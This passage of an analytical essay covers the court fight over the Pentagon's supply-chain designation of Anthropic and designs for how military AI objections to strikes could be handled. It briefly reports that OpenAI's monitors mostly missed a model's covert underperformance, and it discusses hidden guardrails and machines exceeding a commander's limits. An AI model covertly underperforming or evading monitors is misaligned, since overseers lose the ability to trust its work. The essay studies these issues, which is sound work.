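Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. In her dissent, she limited "or otherwise manipulate" to subversive or deceptive acts because it follows words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". She wrote that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law describes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced terms it disliked.

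Her warning is plausible because the companies that replaced Anthropic also train their models to refuse some requests, and their public models gave more hard refusals than Claude in FitzGerald and colleagues' tests. The majority's definition seems to fit those companies too. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, called Claude a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description applies equally to Claude's rivals. National Law Review adds that a supplier of ordinary software could meet the definition because it can send updates or cut off customers who don't pay.

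Before excluding a supplier under the Act, the secretary must find that this is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But according to Steptoe, the majority required only that Hegseth's decision be reasonable, and resolved doubts in the government's favour because national security was at stake. This leaves a secretary considerable freedom to choose which developers to exclude.

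On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the panel relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words show which threats it had in mind. The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Unless the court changes the result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work.

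### Contract terms, technical access and training

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. A developer could limit an army's use of a model by contract, by keeping access to the running system, or by training the model. Both sides often conflated these three methods. The table shows how each applied to Claude Gov.

| | Contract terms | Technical access | Training |
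|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer can do | Forbid certain uses | Change a running model or shut it off | Make a model more likely to decline certain tasks |
| What Anthropic had | Two prohibited uses | None after deployment | Control of training before delivery |
| Could it stop a task during an operation? | Not by itself | Yes, if the developer had it | Yes |
| What the Pentagon could do about it | Negotiate or buy elsewhere | Run the model on systems the developer cannot reach | Test the model, ask for a new version or use another one |

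The two limits in dispute were contract terms. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used Claude, so an officer who broke them would not have triggered a shutdown. Deleting the terms would not have changed the model either, so if training had made Claude likely to refuse to select human targets, it would have remained so under an "all lawful uses" clause.

The D.C. Circuit's majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, but it attributed the supply-chain risk largely to how the company trains Claude. A company that accepted the term but trained its model to refuse the same things would pose much the same risk. The government acknowledged this in California, saying that Anthropic could secretly build its own moral and policy judgements into a model whatever the contract allowed. Hidden guardrails of this kind were also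 a concern at a hearing in July, according to Lawfare, and NSPM-11's vendor rule may not cover them.

That concern is reasonable, given that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance. But OpenAI did not report that it had deliberately trained Astra to underperform, and the model was not Anthropic's. The episode is therefore a good reason to test every supplier's models more thoroughly rather than single out Anthropic.

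### What Claude's constitution asks

Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution, which describes the values and behaviour it tries to train into Claude. The D.C. Circuit discussed it as one of the ways the company restricts what the model does. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude may disagree with its users and with Anthropic, raise concerns through legitimate channels, and decline work it considers seriously unethical, much as a conscientious objector would. If Claude declines, it should say so rather than pass off deliberately weakened work as its best. It should not lie to the people responsible for it, sabotage their work, or resist their legitimate attempts to correct, retrain or shut it down.

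A commander would find open refusal much safer than silent refusal. But the constitution does not require Claude to always explain why it is declining, so she may not know the reason.

The constitution also asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But when Claude's overseers disagree about safety, Anthropic's official processes have the final say by default. The constitution's reason is that current laws and norms make the company responsible for Claude's training and oversight, not that Anthropic is especially wise. Giving the developer the final say is sensible for a commercial product, but an army could hardly accept it for a model that its officers rely on in combat.

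Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and says that some specialised models do not fully fit it, so it is an uncertain guide to Claude Gov. The constitution also describes what Anthropic wants from its models, which training may not fully achieve.

### The case for the state

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but cannot remove Amodei. This argument applies even if Anthropic means well and is right. If one company can block lawful military uses because of its values, so can another with worse values, and a change of owner could alter what an army is able to do.

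Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses when the military depends on that supplier for its missions. Some people who want strict limits on surveillance also object on democratic grounds. Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, describes contract terms that set such limits as "reverse regulation", in which private firms set rules for public institutions. Gantt considers these terms undemocratic and brittle, and fears that they will take the place of stronger legal protections.

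An "all lawful uses" standard protects people only as well as the law does. The Pentagon can rewrite or waive Directive 3000.09 by itself, and Amodei's main complaint about surveillance was that the law had fallen behind. But these are mostly reasons for Congress to change the law, because a contract with Anthropic binds the Pentagon only when it uses Anthropic's models.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The brief shows that people who had led the armed forces were willing to oppose the Pentagon over the case. It does not necessarily endorse the two limits, because people can oppose the designation without thinking that a company should restrict the military.

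### The case for the developer

Anthropic's best argument is that it knows how its models fail. An aircraft manufacturer that sets a speed limit for its planes is not trying to command the air force that flies them. Amodei wrote to the Pentagon in January that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models, not from second-guessing the military's expertise. Studies also support caution about autonomous weapons. Language models have chosen civilian targets in simulated wars and given different answers to the same nuclear crisis, although those studies did not test Claude Gov inside a weapon.

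A limit justified by safety should depend on tests. If trials showed that Claude could identify targets reliably in the conditions where the Pentagon wanted to use it, the safety argument would lose most of its force. That argument applies less well to the surveillance limit, because much of the danger there is that Claude would be effective. Anthropic's position was never only about performance, since it said that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

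A developer may also decline to sell for moral reasons. The two sides were closer on this than their public statements suggested. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth said he had plenty to choose from. If the company is free not to sell and the state is free not to buy, neither has to accept the other's terms. This works much less well once troops depend on a model, so both should agree on any limits before an operation and keep them unchanged until it ends.

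Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to sell, which could have upset this balance. He did not carry out the threat, so neither ruling decides whether the government could make a developer retrain a model or supply one without its usual limits.

### Terms other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. By OpenAI's published account, the agreement lets the Pentagon use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every target, so this clause forbids less than Anthropic's limit did.

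OpenAI also said that it would provide its models only through the cloud, keep control of its own safety software and have security-cleared staff involved. If that is accurate, it accepted looser contract terms than Anthropic wanted but kept more technical access than Anthropic had. A commander who mainly feared that a company might interfere during an operation would have had more reason to worry about OpenAI's arrangement than Anthropic's. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was a rival that had just won Pentagon business.

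Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5* relays Andreas Kirsch's criticism that the vague wording of Google's contract lets the Pentagon do whatever it wants. Some 600 Google employees had signed a letter urging the company not to give in. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so the terms a company accepts do not always reflect the views of the people who build its models.

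### Decision sovereignty through replaceable models

Under a proposal called decision sovereignty, a state would keep control of its military decisions by making every model replaceable, so that no supplier's refusal could stop an operation. The military would need to hold its own data and test cases, and connect models to its systems in a standard way. It could then switch models without rebuilding everything around them.

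The removal of Claude offers some evidence on how well a military can switch models. In March the Pentagon gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The change took about seven months and, according to Palantir, did not affect operations. That is fast for replacing software across a military, but an officer whose model refuses to produce an urgent artillery plan needs a second model that is already installed and tested.

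Being able to replace one model with another protects a military against a contract dispute or a supplier that shuts off its product. It helps less when most models refuse the same request, and it may tempt officers to keep trying models until one accepts. Suppose four models each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly accepting an unlawful plan. The chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%, so an officer who can try all four loses much of the protection that refusals provide. She should at least have to report the earlier refusals to whoever approves the plan.

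Companies' limits would also matter less. If one supplier prohibits the use of its model for mass surveillance, the Pentagon can give the work to another that allows it. A country that wanted to keep such a limit would have to put it into law, where it would apply to every model the military used.

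## How can a system carry machine dissent without weakening command?

An army that uses a military model has to decide what happens in the minutes after the model contradicts an order, regardless of who trained it. The main choice is who acts. In each design below, the machine has only the authority that a commander has given it and can withdraw, and the design depends on the machine reporting its objection openly.

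### Five ways to handle an objection

The table describes what each design does when a program objects to a strike that a commander has ordered.

| Design | What happens when the machine objects | What happens if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | A warning appears on the approving officer's screen | The strike goes ahead |
| Advice with a required response | The approving officer must accept or reject the warning and give a reason | The order waits for her answer |
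| Machine hold | The program blocks the strike until a named officer lifts the hold | The strike stays blocked, unless the commander has set another default |
| Referral | The objection goes to a higher commander, who decides | The strike waits, or the decision returns to the first commander |
| Delegated action | The machine changes how it carries out the order, within limits the commander has stated | The machine continues within those limits |

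Suppose a headquarters reviews 300 targets a day and its program objects to 30 of them. Under the advice-only design, reading each warning might take ten seconds, or five minutes a day. But warnings are easy to ignore, and commanders reportedly ignored them before the Minab strike.

If each required response takes two minutes, answering the 30 objections takes an hour of staff time. This design fails when officers type "checked, proceed" 30 times. The form can make that harder by requiring details a reviewer can verify, such as the date and source of the latest observation of the building.

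A hold gives someone time to look again. If each check needs 20 minutes of drone time, 30 checks a day take the headquarters ten hours of it. A check that finishes before the planned strike causes no delay. Holds fail if the named officer is unreachable, or if false alarms and enemy tricks become so common that she lifts every hold without looking.

Referral takes the decision away from the commander who wants the strike. But at 15 minutes each, a general would need seven and a half hours to review the 30 objections, and three such headquarters would need 22 and a half hours, so referral suits rare disputes better than routine ones. The general may also rely on the same outdated record as everyone below and mistake their agreement for confirmation.

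Delegated action takes time beforehand, when the commander writes the limits and rehearses with the machine, but very little during the operation. It fails when the limits leave out something important, such as the field hospital behind the bridge, and the commander may not find out until the machine has acted.

### Automatic collision avoidance in the F-16

American fighter aircraft such as the F-16 already carry the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which overrides the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and hands control back.

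The Air Force had first tried systems that only warned pilots of collisions with the ground. A warning has to leave the pilot time to react, so warnings often came too early and pilots learned to ignore them, according to Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012) in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*. Other pilots were overloaded, disoriented or unconscious and missed the warnings. A Pentagon study in 2005–06 found that the rate of these crashes had not changed despite numerous warning systems, according to Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*.

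Auto GCAS repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). It locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, scans the ground ahead, divides that area into strips and keeps the highest point in each. These points form a terrain profile. If the predicted path touches the profile, the system starts the roll and pull-up.

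Test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up at the limit of their comfort to help establish how long the system should wait before starting a recovery. Niedober and colleagues report that pilots accepted a recovery if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it would still clear the ground. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) turns this idea into a mathematical test. The test requires, among other conditions, that at least one control reach its maximum before the aircraft's closest approach, because a recovery that never needs full control could have started later.

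This late trigger makes it much easier to tell whether the pilot or the system is right. A pilot who was conscious and knew where the ground was would already have pulled up, so the lack of a response is strong evidence that something is wrong.

Pilots can switch off the ground collision avoidance system, and they originally insisted on being able to override it at any point in a recovery. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an account of tests on a 1998 prototype, reports that an override lasting 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height. The engineers therefore blocked the pilot's control of roll and yaw during the recovery. The pilot could still pull up harder, or cancel the manoeuvre with a switch on the control stick or a firm push. This kept the pilot's authority to stop the system but made it harder to ruin a recovery by accident.

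For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms mattered most to the pilots' trust. The pilots also liked two arrows on the display that move together as a recovery approaches. Lyons and colleagues warn that the arrows could tempt pilots to fly closer to the ground.

The system's record is very good. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports that tests ending in 2010 included 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both counts are undated and probably come from different years. One survivor was a student who passed out in a turn of more than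 8 g while his instructor radioed him to recover.

Very few military decisions resemble the one Auto GCAS makes. It uses known physics and a map, and makes no learned judgement about what an object is. The terrain isn't disguised, pilots almost never intend to hit it, and a recovery takes seconds. A program that classifies buildings has to work with old records and an enemy who hides. There is also no moment by which a competent officer would certainly have cancelled a mistaken strike, so an officer's failure to cancel is weak evidence that she has made a mistake.

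The system's priorities don't transfer well either. Griffin and colleagues list three requirements in order: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. If preventing a collision might interfere with the mission, the system becomes inactive. A hold on a strike against a suspected school has to do the opposite, because its purpose is to interfere with a mission that may be unlawful.

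The Air Force has begun testing the idea on a harder task. Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* describes a project that uses AI to avoid surface-to-air missiles in much the same way. In February, an experimental jet using AI evaded a simulated missile, according to AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026). But an enemy can fake a missile launch, and a pilot may knowingly accept some danger to finish an attack, so an automatic turn could override a sound decision.

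### Meaningful Human Command

Auto GCAS acts for a few seconds, whereas *Meaningful Human Command* proposes letting machines act for much longer under mission command. The commander's orders would state the purpose, the limits and the events that the machine must report, all in a form the machine can process.

In the paper's fictional example, a soldier needs urgent surgery, but anti-aircraft threats rule out a helicopter, so the commander sends him to hospital in an uncrewed vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, with estimates of journey time, exposure to the enemy and risk of breakdown. The commander chooses a partly covered track and prioritises concealment over speed. He tells the vehicle to report any unusual exposure and notify him, with a recommendation, if a detour adds more than 5% to the journey. The vehicle repeats the order back to him.

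On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected. It slows down, which adds 2 to 3%, and reports the change. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, but it doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when he hears about it partway through.

This ends well, but the order only required the vehicle to notify the commander of a detour above 5%. It did not specify whether the vehicle should wait for a reply or what it should do if the link failed, so the built-in failsafe decided. The commander could have covered this in the order by allowing any detour of up to 10% if the vehicle could not reach him for two minutes. For an armed vehicle requesting permission to attack, he would normally order it to hold fire until he answered.

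*Meaningful Human Command* also relies too heavily on the story. Bunker had earlier judged that shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative applied only partly to machines. The paper uses the story to argue that all four apply, some in a limited form, though it agrees with Bunker that mutual trust does not. But the vehicle's success is invented, so it is not evidence that a real vehicle would succeed. The paper acknowledges that researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side and have not defined it for the machine. A useful trial would give a real vehicle many such orders, cut its link at awkward moments and count how often it broke a limit or defeated the purpose of the order.

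### Synthesized command

Elise Annett and James Giordano, who work at the US National Defense University, want people to have closer control over the use of force. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), they propose "synthesized command", in which a system's freedom depends on its task. Software that sorts intelligence could have considerable freedom, while selecting or attacking a target would need immediate human approval. Designers would write the system's basic logic, commanders would set the limits of the mission, and supervisors in the field could override its recommendations or stop it. Any anomaly would have to produce a signal early enough for someone to act before harm occurred. Annett and Giordano concede that human involvement takes time, but argue that the delay allows more accurate judgement.

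Annett and Giordano's later article in *Breaking Defense*, "Synthesized Command & Control", argues that a final approval comes too late to give people control. By then, algorithms may have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving the officer with few real choices. They would therefore build the commander's intent into every earlier step, as constraints and numerical weights.

One model describes a system's behaviour as a spectrum, *A*(*f*), where *f* is how quickly each part of it changes. Intent and policy change slowly, while reactions to local events change quickly. A weighting function, *W*(*f*), strengthens or weakens each part to produce the behaviour people see, *S*(*f*).

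This is still closer to a metaphor than a design, and the article reports no tests. Weights that favoured long-standing objectives could suppress fast-changing signals, such as new evidence that a building has become a clinic. The weights are meant to adapt to context, but the ban on attacking civilians should be a fixed constraint that no weighting can reduce. The point about timing is sound regardless of the mathematics. A program that checks buildings should run while the staff are still drafting the target list, and again before the strike.

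Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, also warn of "insubordination by algorithm", when a system does something unanticipated that exceeds the commander's intent. The vehicle carrying the wounded soldier broke a numerical limit to serve that intent, so it is unclear whether the phrase applies. A commander can avoid this uncertainty by stating which limits the machine may break if it loses contact and which it may never break.

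### In the Moment

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has responded to divergence between human and machine judgement by trying to make machines decide more like people soldiers already trust. DARPA (2022) announced the In the Moment programme for decisions such as battlefield triage, where two experienced leaders may reasonably choose differently. In *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to the system.

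*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes one way to test this. Researchers give a model a triage scenario with several possible answers, each labelled as high or low in a trait such as risk aversion. They then ask the model to decide as a person with a given level of that trait would, and check whether it picks the matching answer.

*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues) reports results from 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The traits studied included how much people prioritised their own safety, favoured patients from their own unit, or judged patients by their responsibility for what had happened. Adjusted models matched the target better than unadjusted ones on all four traits tested. When participants had to choose a model to delegate to, they chose the one adjusted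 to resemble them over the unadjusted one 85% of the time.

Participants also trusted a model more when its decisions resembled their own, but the correlation was only 0.22 to 0.23, so resemblance accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. The scenarios had no single right answer, so the results show which decisions medics preferred but not whether patients would do better.

A model adjusted to a commander's style will probably contradict him less often, including when his style is the problem. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, so a model that copied a medic's preference for his own unit could be copying a violation. An army could reasonably adjust a model's style for choosing among lawful plans, but it should not adjust the program that checks whether a building is a clinic. This distinction will matter more as the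 programme expands. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, written by one of the developers, says that the second phase began in April 2025, covers cybersecurity and aims at delegation with the human off the loop.

### A flagged target, from order to review

Suppose a colonel wants an air strike at 15:00 on a building that the target list describes as an ammunition store. Nobody is firing from it. The general commanding the division has ordered a machine hold on any fixed building that the program rates as at least 10% likely to be civilian. His order names Major Ortiz as the officer who can lift the hold and Captain Lund as her deputy.

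Before Ortiz sees any output from the program, she records her own estimate, an 85% chance that the building is an ammunition store. The colonel orders the strike at 14:00. Two minutes later the program places a hold on it and shows Ortiz this display:

| Item | Display |
|---|---|
| Estimate | 70% chance that the building is in civilian use, probably as a clinic |
| Past record | 28 of 40 similar flags in this region proved right |
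| Evidence for civilian use | People queuing outside six days ago; a public map lists a clinic |
| Evidence against | Lorries unloading at night nine days ago |
| Weak points | Nobody has checked the target record for 26 months; no images from the past two days |
| What would help most | A drone pass in daylight |

The past record shows Ortiz how reliable the 70% figure is in her area. With only 40 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 82%. Each piece of evidence links to the original image or report, because the program's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached the estimate.

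The program also notifies the colonel and the aircrew of the hold at once, so that nobody relies on the strike. If Ortiz does not answer by 14:10, the alert goes to Lund, and at 14:20 to the general. If nobody has answered by 14:40, the aircraft move to another task and the hold remains. This default suits a fixed building. If rockets were coming from the building, the program would, under the general's order, warn without holding the strike, and the commander under fire would decide.

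Ortiz opens the alert at 14:05. She can cancel the strike, order a check or lift the hold. To lift it, she must cite an observation newer than the program's evidence and sign her name. She sends a drone, which arrives at 14:21 and films patients and an ambulance at the door, with no sign of soldiers. At 14:26 she cancels the strike and tells the colonel why. If he still thinks the building is a military target, he can take the case to the general, who has to watch the footage before deciding.

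If the drone had filmed soldiers carrying crates and no civilians, Ortiz could have lifted the hold at 14:26 and the aircraft could have struck on time. The objection would only have used some of the brigade's drone time.

The log records the program's version, everything on the display, Ortiz's first estimate, the items she opened, the drone footage, her decision and her reason, all with times. A reviewer outside the brigade receives a copy that nobody in the brigade can alter. Annett and Giordano propose a similar archive but warn that tracing an output to its data does not justify it morally. Ortiz therefore has to give the reason for the decision herself.

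Within a week, the reviewer finds that a clinic moved into the building eight months earlier. She corrects the target record and asks analysts to recheck other buildings that nobody has examined for two years. She also scores both estimates by squaring the difference between the stated probability of civilian use and the true value, which is 1 because the building was in civilian use. Lower scores are better. Ortiz's 15% scores 0.72 and the program's 70% scores 0.09. One case proves little, but average scores over several hundred cases would show whose estimates deserve more weight.

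### What to measure

The history of Auto GCAS shows why an army needs complete counts. Shapiro recounts that in 2003 Col. Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, reviewed a study of fighter crashes and found it unusable because it had no denominators. After he added hours flown, the pattern became clear, and he used the results to argue for the system. A headquarters likewise has to count every flag and every strike, including those nobody remembers.

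The human override rate, here the share of holds that officers lift, does not by itself show whether they lifted the right ones. Suppose two headquarters each have 100 strikes put on hold, and officers at each lift 60 of the holds. At the first, 57 of the 60 buildings prove to be military, and at the second, 45. Both override rates are 60 percent, but the first headquarters has struck three civilian buildings and the second has struck 15.

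Reviewers therefore need to find out whether the officer or the program was right. They should investigate both cancelled and completed strikes, and a random sample of targets that the program did not flag. Otherwise they will miss military targets that officers wrongly spared and civilian buildings that both the officer and the program mistook for military targets. Some outcomes will stay unknown, and reviewers should report how many.

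Average response times can also hide problems. If half the answers take four seconds and half take ten minutes, the average is about five minutes, which looks careful. It is more informative to report the share of holds lifted in under ten seconds and the share that reached the time limit. Reviewers should still read a sample of the logs before criticising anyone for a fast answer.

Planted errors test officers' attention directly because the testers already know the right answers. In exercises with no connection to live weapons, testers can insert out-of-date target records, false civilian flags and civilian buildings that the program wrongly clears. Using all three shows whether officers follow or reject the program too readily. If officers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between about 67% and 89%. Even if they catch all 50, they could be missing about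 6% of such errors. Testers should also include mistakes copied from real reviews, because officers may learn to recognise invented ones.
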